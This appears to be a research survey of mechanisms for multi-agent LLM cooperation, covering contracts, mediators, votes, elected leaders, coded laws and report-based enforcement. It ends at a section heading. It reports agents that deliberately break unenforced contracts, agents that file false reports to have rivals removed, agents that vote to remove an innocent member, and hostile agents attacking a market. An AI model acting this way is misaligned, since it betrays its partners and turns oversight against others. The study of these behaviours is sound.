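The agents designed the contracts and mediators themselves:

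1. Each agent proposes a design. A contract sets a payment for each action, which the player either pays to the others or receives from them. A mediator's plan sets the action it will play for each possible number of delegators.
2. The agents vote on the proposals, and each can approve as many as it likes. The proposal with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random.
3. If the winner is a contract, each agent decides whether to sign, and the contract takes effect only if all do. If it is a mediator, each agent can delegate or choose its own move.
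4. The agents play the game once, and the software makes any payments or delegated moves.

The table scales the results so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which more successful models became more common.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
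|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No institution | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

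Contracts did best on average, but almost all of their lead over mediation came from the public goods game. One likely reason is that a cautious mediator cooperates only if all three players in that game delegate. If each player delegated 80% of the time, two players would both delegate in 64% of games, but all three would delegate in only 51%. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even after the group had chosen a mediator. GPT-4o sometimes concluded that delegating was its best move but then chose at random to remain unpredictable.

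Agents accepted the winning contract more consistently. In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time. The two exceptions were mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the trust game. In the trust game, most models also struggled to write a contract that made cooperation stable. Claude succeeded 83% of the time, and the others between 50% and 67%.

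Contracts benefited some models much more than others. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude earned about 0.85 points with contracts, less than the one point it would have earned if nobody had contributed. That figure varied widely between repeats, but it shows that a contract can raise the group's total while leaving a cooperative member worse off. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

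The reputation results conflict with the theory that agents need to know whom a partner refused to help. Agents did slightly worse when the record also included the histories of a partner's earlier partners. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, which would give a selfish agent no reason to earn a good record.

### When users switch to the models that earn more

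The simulation behind the last column of the table uses replicator dynamics, a standard model of how successful strategies spread. It starts with equal shares of the six models and works out each model's average payoff against the current mix. It then updates the shares by the rule

new share = old share × exp(0.1 × payoff) / Z,

where Z is a number that makes the new shares add up to 1. Tewolde and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 steps. A model that earns half a point more than another gains about 5% on it at each step. If the two start out equally common and the gap in payoff persists, the better one will outnumber the other by nearly 150 to one after 100 steps.

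Without an institution, this process eliminated what little cooperation there was. GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated, so it earned the least and its share shrank. The other models then had no cooperators left to exploit, and the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

Under repetition, mediation and contracts, the models that cooperated badly lost out. A model that failed to delegate missed the gains from cooperation, so its share of the population shrank and the remaining models met more partners that did delegate. Against the final population under mediation, GPT-4o averaged 0.25, while Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.00. Models that did well at first sometimes fell behind as the population changed. In one public goods example with contracts, Qwen ranked second in the original mix but second to last by the end.

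Willis and colleagues found that in games without contracts or mediators, users who copied successful agents moved towards selfish ones, especially in large groups. Together, the two studies suggest that pressure to earn more can destroy cooperation or strengthen it, depending on whether the institution makes cooperation profitable.

However, selection can remove only agents whose owners respond to payoffs. It would not remove a hostile agent whose owner is willing to lose points, or a faulty one whose owner isn't paying attention. CoopEval did not test agents like these, because all six models had instructions to maximise their points.

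### A market with 16 defectors

Ng and Shen's simulated marketplace did include agents that ignored incentives. Each of its 18 traders produced one of three goods, losing one unit of utility for every item it made and gaining three for every item it consumed of the other two goods. Each trader bartered with seven to nine neighbours and could defect by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. An agent that made two items, swapped them for one of each of the other goods and consumed them would gain a net four units of utility in a round.

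Each run lasted 200 rounds. At round 51, the experimenters added four programs that always defected. They added four more at round 101 and eight more at round 151. The table shows honest traders' average utility in the first 50 rounds, the last 50 rounds and the whole run.

| Institution | How it worked | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out a trade if both sides delegate | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
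| Changing partners | Traders see reputation scores and can cut or request links | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Outside regulator | Warnings, fines of 2 to 6, then a three-round suspension | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | Traders rely on talk and memory | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A trader that breaks a contract pays the victim 6 | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees scores based on past trades | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
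| Complaints | Filing costs 1; a guilty trader pays 5 and the victim gets 3 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Sanctions | A trader pays 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation produced the most utility, 29% more than messages alone. When both sides delegated, the program exchanged the goods simultaneously, so neither side could cheat. Traders used it for 57.8% of their trades, and no trader defected in the rest. Ng and Shen suggest that traders had less reason to cheat because their partners could always insist on mediation. The instructions also called delegation the traders' strongest tool against defection, which may have encouraged them to use it. The regulator produced less utility than mediation but spread it much more equally.

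Ng and Shen ran each institution only once, with only one model. The 25-point gap between contracts and reputation could easily be due to chance, and another model might produce a different ranking.

Much of the gap between institutions had also appeared before any defectors arrived. In the first 50 rounds, traders that could sanction each other earned 41% less than traders with only messages. Ng and Shen attribute the poor result to traders leaving punishment to others, but a market where nobody punished anyone should have performed about as well as the one with only messages. Traders may instead have lost utility by punishing each other, or traded less for fear of punishment, but the figures don't show which.

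Scores alone may have done little because each trader already remembered how its partners had behaved. When traders could also use the scores to choose new partners, the market did considerably better.

Ng and Shen replaced the simple defectors in the mediated market with hostile LLM agents. The most effective attack cut honest traders' utility by 13.3% but did not cause a collapse.

### Why contracts did worse in the market

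Agents in CoopEval had much more to gain from a contract than traders in the market did. If a pair in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma rejects a contract, both will probably defect and get 1 each instead of 2. Traders in the market met the same neighbours repeatedly and remembered who had cheated, so they could often trade safely without a contract. Signing one added a step and the risk of a penalty.

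Traders proposed 4,817 contracts, but other traders rejected 723 of them and let 725 expire. Each trade under contract also needed a proposal, a review, a signature and then delivery, whereas one contract in CoopEval covered the whole game. The market with contracts completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the market with messages alone.

The fall in trade exaggerates the damage, though. With less than a quarter as many trades, honest traders earned only 7% less, so the average trade under contract must have been worth much more. Contracts also did relatively better as defectors arrived. Traders with contracts were 47 units behind those with only messages in the first 50 rounds, but four units ahead in the last 50. If further runs showed the same pattern, that would suggest contracts are worth using only once defectors are common.

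Traders also broke 708 (21%) of the 3,330 signed contracts that came due. The penalty was 6 regardless of the trade's size. Since each unit is worth 3 to a trader that needs it, a trader that owed more than two units could do better by keeping them, paying the penalty and swapping them elsewhere. A penalty that grew with the size of the trade would remove this incentive, but it would not deter a program that always defects. In CoopEval, agents could write contracts with payments large enough to make cooperation the best choice, and the software always collected them.

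The form of a contract can matter as much as its terms. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical LLM agents cross a board of coloured squares. Each agent had to give up coloured chips to move, and on some boards each needed two chips from the other to finish. The agents could promise to give up chips for each other's moves, but without a contract they broke about a third of those promises.

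Across all boards, contracts in the form of computer code raised the pairs' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On the boards where each agent needed the other, the share of games in which both finished was:

| No contract | Contract in code | Contract in ordinary language |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 79% | 46% |

The ordinary-language contracts were enforced too, by another model that reread the negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered it. Both types covered about 2.6 squares a game, although the agents needed four chips from each other in total. Agents with coded contracts usually went on making deals for the rest, while those with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many further deals and often cited the contract as a reason not to trade. A vague or incomplete agreement can therefore leave a pair worse off than no agreement.

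### Who makes sure that agents keep their word?

CoopEval and the marketplace both relied on software that recorded every action correctly and carried out every payment or delegated move as promised. Outside a simulation, someone has to provide that service, and the agents have to trust that provider.

Recent models often break agreements that nobody enforces. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol as customers and suppliers in an 11-week supply contract. Customers paid and suppliers delivered in alternate weeks. The models were told to maximise their own payoff, and their partners were programs that kept to the contract unless the model broke it first.

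The agents broke the contract without provocation in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate as a customer, and it typically withheld the last payment after receiving all the goods. By then its partner could no longer retaliate, as in the final round of a repeated game. Agents broke easy contracts about as often as difficult ones, so the breaches did not happen simply because the contracts were too hard to keep. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94% of the breaches by customers as deliberate.

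Telling the agents not to break contracts, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut the breach rate to between 3% and 13%. This helps explain why unenforced agreements worked so well for Huang and colleagues, who prompted agents to honour their commitments. In a mixed population, though, an owner who profits from breaches can leave such instructions out. Some owners would have a reason to, because the instructions also reduced the agents' payoffs.

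*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes stricter enforcement. The two sides sign a contract in a formal language, and a third-party checkpoint blocks each of the agent's actions until the agent proves that the contract allows it. The checkpoint can also hold a payment until the agent proves that it has finished the work, then release it without needing the client's approval. Even a malicious agent cannot break the contract, because enforcement depends on these proofs rather than on the agent's intentions.

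Both sides must still trust whoever runs the checkpoint. A proof must also be able to verify the work, so hidden effort still limits what contracts can do. A program can prove that a payment stayed within budget much more easily than that a report was carefully researched. The design also covers only one agent under one contract so far, while a fishing agreement would need to bind every boat on the lake.

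## Who should write the rules, the agents by vote or an outside designer?

An agreement that binds every boat on a lake must set the same terms for agents that want different things. The agents could vote on those terms, or an outside designer could write them. Ostrom's third principle favours letting members help write the rules, but the lasting communities she studied had a long-term stake in their resource. A mixed population may include members that want to empty it.

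### Why the middle vote is hard to move

Suppose nine agents share a lake that holds 180 tons of fish. The fish double each month, so each agent can take ten tons a month indefinitely. Each agent proposes a monthly catch limit per agent that would apply to the whole group. Six propose ten tons and three propose 30.

The mean of these proposals is 16.7 tons. If everyone fishes up to that limit, the group catches 150 tons, and the remaining 30 grow to only 60. The median, the middle proposal when all nine are in order of size, is ten tons. If everyone fishes up to that limit instead, the lake fills up again.

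Exaggerating doesn't help the minority under the median rule. If the three greedy agents each proposed 70 tons, they would raise the mean to the 30 they wanted, but the median would still be 10. So an agent that wants the limit as close as possible to its preferred catch can do no better than propose that catch.

This protection lasts only while the greedy agents are a minority. If four of the nine are greedy, the median is still ten tons, but with five it jumps to 30, and the nine boats try to catch 270 tons from a lake that holds 180. One owner could create that majority by registering copies of its agent.

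A binding vote also removes the temptation to free-ride. In the seven-agent public goods game, suppose the agents vote on a contribution c that all of them must then make. Each ends with

20 − c + 1.6c = 20 + 0.6c tokens,

so even a completely selfish agent should vote for the full 20. It has no way to keep its own tokens while the others give up theirs. A selfish fisher that plans ahead should likewise vote for a sustainable limit until the last month. The agents that propose 30 tons are therefore more likely to be impatient, faulty or hostile than merely selfish.

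The median works only for proposals that have a natural order, such as numbers. Gupta and colleagues used it in their fishery for the simple programs, which proposed numerical limits. Their language models instead proposed rules in words and voted for one. Each agent then judged for itself whether others were complying.

If each agent has one vote and the proposal with the most votes wins, a minority can beat a majority that splits its vote. Six cooperative agents might divide evenly between three sensible rules, giving each rule two votes, while three greedy agents all vote for unlimited fishing. Tewolde and colleagues avoided this problem by letting agents approve as many contracts as they liked. All six cooperative agents could then approve all three sensible rules.

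### When voters gain nothing from restraint

Some users of a resource have no stake in its future. For example, an AI agent that uses a shared service for a single task may not care whether the service still works tomorrow. If the agent is selfish, it would vote to take everything.

In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) had groups of five people, called generations, draw one after another from a pool of 100 units. Each member could take up to 20. If a generation took 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next one; otherwise, all later generations got nothing. After each generation, there was an 80% chance of another.

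When members chose individually, 68% took ten units or fewer, but the rest usually took enough to ruin the pool. Of the 18 pools that had a second generation, only four reached it intact, and none reached a fourth. In another 20 games, members voted on how much everyone should take, and each received the median amount. Every generation in these games preserved its pool.

Much of the difference arises because a vote requires only a majority of the group to be cooperators, rather than all five members. If each member has an independent 68% chance of being a cooperator, all five cooperate in only 15% of groups, but at least three do in 81%. Voting also raised the share of cooperators to 88%, which puts the chance of a cooperative majority at about 99%. Hauser and colleagues suggest that the vote reassured people who were willing to cooperate but feared that others would not.

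*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) later measured these two effects separately. In its experiment, the pool refilled only if a generation took 40 units or fewer. Some participants knew this threshold, while others knew only that it was between 30 and 50. The researchers applied the median rule to the choices of people who had not voted and calculated what would have happened. The table shows how often the pool refilled in simulations based on the participants' choices.

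| | Threshold known | Threshold uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Individual choices | 19% | 8% |
| The same choices under the median rule | 33% | 56% |
| Choices made by voters | 90% | 78% |

When the threshold was known, most of the improvement came from people asking for less when they voted, but when it was uncertain, most came from the median rule itself.

Neither study tested AI agents. The median rule would work the same way for them, but their behaviour might not change as people's did. A program that always requests 20 units will also vote for 20, and a language model may or may not respond to a vote as reassured people did.

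The vote must also bind everyone. Hauser and colleagues tried a version in which three members had to follow their own median vote while the other two took as much as they liked. If those two took 20 units each, the three voters could save the pool only by taking no more than 10 units in total. In simulations based on participants' choices, 1.5% of pools survived 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five members. The vote would also fail to bind a software agent that had a second route to the resource, such as an account the voting system doesn't control.

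### Electing a leader

Agents can also elect a leader instead of voting on a limit. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. In most runs, eight agents (four neutral voters and four candidates) fished for up to six rounds, and the remaining fish multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3 after each round.

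Each candidate had one of four attitudes. Altruistic candidates put the group's catch ahead of their own, while prosocial ones cared about both but somewhat more about the group's. Individualistic candidates cared mainly about their own catch, and competitive ones also wanted the others to catch less.

Before each round, the candidates wrote policies, and the candidate with the most votes became leader. Every agent then saw the winning policy but could still catch as much as it liked. Only the leader saw exactly what each agent had caught, and it reported to the group before a discussion.

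Across the three models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more in total than groups without a leader and survived 128.6% longer. They also caught 16.7% more than groups with an appointed leader and survived 35.5% longer.

The figure for appointed leaders, however, is an average over all four attitudes, and results varied greatly between them. The table shows the total catch and the number of rounds survived for groups of eight GPT-4o agents. The prompt encouraged honesty in half the runs and allowed lying in the other half.

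| Leader | Catch, honest | Rounds, honest | Catch, lying allowed | Rounds, lying allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected, all groups | 179 | 4.5 | 168 | 4.1 |
| Elected, mostly selfish candidates | 171 | 3.9 | 122 | 1.8 |
| Appointed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 197 | 5.2 |
| Appointed, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 192 | 5.5 |
| Appointed, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 | 124 | 2.0 |
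| Appointed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 100 | 1.0 |

An appointed prosocial leader did better than the average elected leader. A designer who can recognise a prosocial agent could therefore appoint it, or otherwise hold an election to avoid the worst leaders. Voters were good at avoiding them, and often gave competitive candidates no votes. But an election barely helped the group when three of the four candidates were selfish and lying was allowed.

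The comparison with leaderless groups also overstates the effect of the vote, because those groups contained only neutral agents, whereas every group with an election included at least one prosocial candidate. In the honest GPT-4o runs, prosocial and altruistic candidates left fish for the others whether or not they won, taking about three to five units a round when each agent could sustainably take 6.25 on average.

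In this experiment, selfish agents could stand for election but not vote. In a mixed population, some voters would also be selfish, and they might want a selfish leader. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) found this among people. The researchers divided groups of 18 into six "countries" of three, and each country elected a representative to contribute to a shared fund. If the fund missed its target, the countries had a 90% chance of losing all the money they had kept.

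After the first game, voters tended to re-elect representatives who had contributed less. Players who made selfish election pledges voted for a similarly selfish candidate 71% of the time, and those who made fair pledges voted for a fair candidate 79% of the time. Selfish representatives often did well for their own countries because fair representatives contributed more to make up the shortfall.

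The difference between the two experiments probably comes from whom the leader served. In Faulkner and colleagues' experiment, all the voters shared one leader and would suffer if it emptied the lake. In Milinski and colleagues' game, voters chose someone to bargain with outsiders, so they could gain from that person's selfishness. Companies that each run several agents and pick one to negotiate for the rest would be closer to the second case.

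### Laws that run as code

An elected leader on that lake could only give advice, but in GovSim-SelfGovern, Rehm's version of the fishery, agents can pass laws that the software enforces.

1. After fishing and talking, agents can propose laws, each written as a short Python function. A law can limit catches, impose fines, move fish between agents' savings and a common treasury, or remove a member.
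2. The software tests each law on a copy of the simulation. If a law fails, its author receives the error message and has up to two chances to fix it.
3. The agents read a short summary of the law and a preview of its immediate effects, then vote. A majority passes it.
4. The software runs the law in every later round.

Rehm tested eight models on the plentiful lake described earlier, where five agents together needed 35 units of fish a round, and on two lakes whose capacity shrank during the run. The table shows how many of the 40 runs in each condition lasted 12 rounds without an agent starving.

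| Lake | Sustainable catch | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Severely shrinking | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement on the plentiful lake was large, but it was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons. On the shrinking lakes, laws made no significant difference to this measure.

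At its smallest, the severely shrinking lake could feed four agents. The group could save fish while they were plentiful, or it could remove a member. Across all three lakes, 35.4% of proposed catch limits passed, compared with 1.6% of removal laws whose preview named somebody. The preview named nobody if a removal law depended on a future condition, and 7.1% of those laws passed.

Laws with and without a named victim may have differed in other ways, so Rehm took one law from a run and changed only its details. Voters approved it on 8% of ballots when the preview showed that it would immediately remove a named agent, and on 55% when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no victim. If five agents voted independently at these rates, the first version would get a majority in about 0.5% of votes and the second in nearly 60%.

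The voters mentioned the removal in two-thirds of the explanations they gave for their votes on the deferred version, so they had not simply overlooked it. When they were shown the full code instead of the summary, approval of both versions fell, but 35% still approved the deferred removal, compared with 4% for the immediate one.

Delaying a removal affected approval more than concealing which agent would be removed. In a follow-up, voters approved an immediate removal on only 15% of ballots when they knew from the preview that one agent would be removed but not which one. When the removal was deferred, naming the agent reduced approval by 39 percentage points among the agents named, but by only six among other voters.

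Wording also had a large effect. On the severely shrinking lake, agents accepted their own removal on 91% of ballots after reading a sentence about their duty to the community, and on 2.5% after reading one about self-interest. Their approval of removing another agent fell by 28 points when they were told that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, but by only 10 points when they were told that the removed agent would not survive.

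Whoever designs the ballot has a great deal of power, even when the agents write every law. If the ballot previews only a law's immediate effects, agents can't see who would lose later under the laws they are most willing to pass. The designer could instead simulate each law under several possible futures, such as one where a lake is half its present size, and show voters who would lose in each.

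Rehm also tried three changes on the severely shrinking lake. When the group started with 100 units in its treasury, survival without starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%. That reserve could cover a shortfall of seven units for 14 rounds, and in ten of the 11 successful runs all five agents survived. Letting models reason longer also raised the rate to 27.5%, but all of those groups removed members. Giving one agent the power to pass laws without a vote raised the rate to 15%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. All the dictators' removal laws passed, but dictators enacted fewer laws than groups that voted.

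None of Rehm's agents had instructions to be uncooperative. They were mostly deciding whether to sacrifice a member that had done nothing wrong, and they may be more willing to act against one that has done something wrong. In the experiment where groups could vote to return a greedy outsider's catch, the vote greatly improved results.

### Rules from an outside designer

An outside designer can try many sets of rules in simulation before imposing one. In 2020, Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce did this with taxes in the AI Economist project. Reinforcement learning agents gathered materials, traded and built houses, while a second learning system adjusted their income tax. The resulting taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over a standard formula from economics. The agents learned to avoid some of the tax by alternating between high and low incomes,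 so the designer had to find rules that still worked when agents tried to get around them.

"Democratic AI", published by Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022, had people vote between a rule designed by a learning system and rules designed by humans. Players with unequal amounts of money chose how much to invest in a common fund, and the rule determined how the returns were shared. The system learned to compensate players who had started with less and to penalise free-riders. The majority of voters preferred its rule to the human-designed ones.

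More recent work searches for rules in ordinary language. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, placed six LLM agents on a small grid. The agents formed two teams of three, which gathered materials for separate building projects. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminated the agent that had contributed least, so only two of the six could survive all 40 turns. Agents could attack or rob each other to avoid being last. Kumar and colleagues scored each run as

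0.5 × progress on the projects + 0.3 × share of agents surviving − 0.2 × conflict,

with a minimum of zero. Because four agents always had to go, the maximum was 0.6.

The search kept three separate populations of ten constitutions, each a list of rules in order of priority. A language model read the results of simulated runs and proposed changes, and every five iterations the best constitutions spread between populations. After 30 iterations, the researchers compared the winner with three other constitutions. The first told agents to sabotage and hoard, the second told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the third.

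| Constitution | Score | Project progress | Actions spent on communication and other social acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 0 | 26% | 10.2% |
| Helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The evolved constitution's first rule was to deposit any needed materials immediately. Kumar and colleagues argue that specific rules like this make agents predictable, so they have less need to talk. That is plausible, but an agent could take only one action per turn, so sending a message meant not working that turn. Talking less might bring little benefit if agents could send messages without using a turn.

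The comparison with Claude was also uneven, because Claude wrote its constitution in one attempt, from a prompt that described the game but not the scoring formula, while the search received scores throughout. The search did not always find good rules. The best scores from five separate searches ranged from 0.255 to 0.577.

The main limitation for mixed populations is that these constitutions were only prompt instructions, which nothing enforced and an agent's owner could leave out. Every agent also ran on the same model.

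### Evolved rules against voted rules

*Internal vs. External*, by Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, compares this kind of search with voting. Six agents played the grid game, a public goods game or a trading game. In the voting version, the agents started with no rules. Every ten turns, each could propose up to two amendments, and the group voted on them without debate. In the other version, the agents received a fixed constitution from an evolutionary search. Each figure below is a score like the one in the grid study, averaged over ten runs.

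| Game | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.438 |

Evolved rules did clearly better in the first two games, but the differences in trading were not statistically significant. A general rule may not help much in trading because a good trade depends on what each side privately needs.

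The public goods constitution required agents to contribute all ten of their tokens each round, announce that they would, and spend one token punishing anyone who gave less. The search had produced it for a game that multiplied contributions by 1.5. The researchers then lowered the multiplier without changing the constitution.

| Multiplier | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
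| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

With a multiplier of 0.75, six agents that contribute 60 tokens in total get back only 45, so they would do better to keep everything. But the rule in the evolved constitution was still to contribute. Agents that voted could see the new multiplier and did better, though not as well as if they had all stopped contributing. A designer who expected the multiplier to change could have evolved rules under several values, or added a rule to contribute only when it was above 1.

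None of the 30 groups that voted proposed costly peer punishment. The paper argues that this explains much of the gap between voted and evolved rules, and that a self-governing group is reluctant to penalize its own members.

Its own results give reason to doubt this. Of the 30 final constitutions, 29 included penalties, but the overseer and the software that were supposed to apply them never did. The voted rules might have worked much better if the software had enforced them, as software enforced the laws in Rehm's fishery.

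The prompts also differed. The prompt for the evolutionary search explained why agents gain by free-riding, described punishment and gave the scoring formula. The prompt for evaluating constitutions asked whether the rules helped to resist free-riding and used punishment strategically. Agents invited to propose amendments were asked more generally about unhelpful rules, gaps and eliminated agents. The search therefore had much stronger hints to consider punishment.

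The scores suggest that the evolved rules helped by making punishment rarer. With a multiplier of 1, contributing only moves tokens between agents and cannot make the group richer. Yet groups with the evolved constitution ended with about 15% more wealth than groups with no rules. Punishment is the only way to destroy wealth in the game, and the scores of the groups without rules include a small deduction that matches the formula's penalty for punishment. However, the paper's appendix lists spending on punishment as zero in every run. If the scores are right, agents without rules wasted tokens punishing each other, while agents with the evolved rules all contributed and had almost nobody to punish.

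The agents and the search all used one model, GPT-OSS-120B. The model proposed peer punishment when writing rules for the search, so its failure to do so as a voter probably reflects the task and prompt more than a general tendency to avoid punishment. Another model might vote differently, since models vary widely in how much they punish. The experiment had no agents instructed to ignore the rules, so it doesn't show whether voted or evolved rules would work better in a mixed population.

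### Combining the two

*Internal vs. External* proposes a hybrid, in which a search produces the first constitution and the agents can then amend it. The voting experiments already combined outside design with self-government to some extent. Hauser and colleagues decided that the median vote would win and bind everyone, and that nobody could ask for more than 20 units. Rehm decided what a law could change and what voters would see.

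On the lake with nine agents, an outside designer could have the software reject any total catch above half the fish. The agents would vote on limits up to that maximum, which is ten tons each when the lake is full. Even if five agents demanded 30 tons each, they could not empty the lake, so the group would no longer need a cooperative majority to survive. If the fish began to reproduce more slowly, the designer's maximum would be too high, but a cooperative majority could still vote to catch less.

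## What happens when uncooperative agents turn enforcement against others?

A catch limit does little unless someone notices when an agent exceeds it. Software can count fish, but it takes judgement to decide whether an advertisement is deceptive or a chatbot's answer is harmful. Having a strong model read everything that thousands of agents write would be expensive. Letting the agents report each other would be cheaper, but they could also use reports to get rid of their rivals.

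Ye and Steinhardt studied how agents use this power in three simulated environments, each lasting up to 15 rounds:

- **Social media:** 16 to 64 agents each advertise a product, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourite posts. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
- **Chatbots:** 16 to 64 agents compete in pairs to answer the same request, and five simulated users pick the better answer. The rules come from OpenAI's policies.
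- **Fishing:** Four to 20 agents share a lake that holds 3,000 fish, and each can take up to 100 a round. The rules, adapted from a United Nations code, require sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

An agent that the system removes earns nothing from then on. Half of each population was cooperative and half uncooperative, and all the agents ran on versions of Qwen3-Next-80B. Some uncooperative agents were the models fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, and others had one of the three hostile prompts described earlier. The first prompt ordered agents to win at all costs, the second only hinted that they could use enforcement to remove competitors, and the third ordered them to file reports against rivals.

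### False reports that nobody taught

Under the simplest rule, any report immediately removes its target. In the social media and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned uncooperative agents used this rule against their competitors, and the system removed cooperative agents nearly as fast as uncooperative ones. The fine-tuning data contained nothing about reporting, yet some of these agents reasoned explicitly about eliminating the competition. One planned to report a rival whose post about a speaker might draw customers away.

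Advertisers have a clear incentive to report each other. If 16 of them share 64 votes equally, each gets four a round, but if half disappear, the rest get eight each. An advertiser also loses nothing by filing a report.

In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports, and the system removed uncooperative agents faster than cooperative ones. Ye and Steinhardt explain that an overfishing rival threatens the reporter's own future catch, whereas an honest advertiser competes for votes just as a dishonest one does. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because removing a careful fisher also leaves more fish for everyone else. The lake can produce at most 225 fish a round, or about 56 each for four agents, but two agents could each take the maximum of 100 indefinitely. A self-interested agent that planned far enough ahead would therefore report careful fishers too.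 The fine-tuned agents may not have planned that far, or they may have found accurate reports easier to write because every catch was public.

In the fishery, agents with hostile prompts filed far more false reports than the fine-tuned agents, even when told only to win at all costs, and most of the population was gone within three rounds. In the other two environments, that prompt increased false reports only modestly, and prompted agents approached the fine-tuned agents' rate only when the prompt hinted at using enforcement to remove competitors.

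The main pattern also appeared with another model, GPT-OSS-120B. The chatbot prompts may have encouraged it slightly, since they asked agents to consider their leaderboard position and whether their last opponent deserved a report. But the cooperative agents received the same prompt and still had a low rate of false reports.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms, each of which tries to fix a weakness in an earlier one.

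1. **Remove on report.** Any report removes its target.
2. **Check the report.** A small, cheap model reads the rules, the target's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason. The system removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation.
3. **Remove false accusers.** The same model checks each report, and if it rejects one, the system removes the agent that filed it.
4. **Weight reports by the accuser's record.** Each agent has a reliability score, which rises when the model upholds its reports and falls when it rejects them. A report adds the accuser's score to a running total against the target, and the model checks the target only when the total reaches two-thirds.
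5. **Add escalating penalties.** This works like the weighted version, except that each rejected report counts more heavily than the one before.

If the model only checks reports, a false accuser can keep trying without penalty. Suppose the model upholds one false report in ten. A cooperative agent that a rival falsely accuses in each of 15 rounds then has a 79% chance of being removed. Removing false accusers prevents this, but it also means that the model's mistakes can get honest reporters removed. If the model rejects one true report in ten, an honest agent that files one in every round has the same 79% chance of being removed over those 15 rounds.

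Reliability scores let an agent survive a mistake while reducing the influence of its later reports. With v upheld reports and f rejected ones, the score under equal weights is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

This treats every newcomer as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one. A new agent starts with a score of two-thirds, so its first report alone triggers a check. If that report is rejected, its score falls to one-half, and its next report triggers a check only if there is already something against the target.

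An agent can exploit equal weights by mixing true reports with false ones. If it files two true reports for every false one, its score stays at two-thirds however long it continues. Making each rejected report count k = 3 times as much raises the requirement to six true reports for every false one. With escalation, the first rejected report counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on:

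(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

The table shows the score of an agent with four upheld and four rejected reports, and how many reports from agents with that score would trigger a check. The last column gives the maximum number of false reports an agent could file among 300 reports while keeping its score at two-thirds or above.

| Weighting | Score | Reports needed for a check | False reports possible in 300 |
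|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6/11 = 0.55 | 2 | 100 |
| Rejected reports count triple | 6/19 = 0.32 | 3 | 42 |
| Triple and escalating | 6/37 = 0.16 | 5 | 9 |

### Removing the right agents

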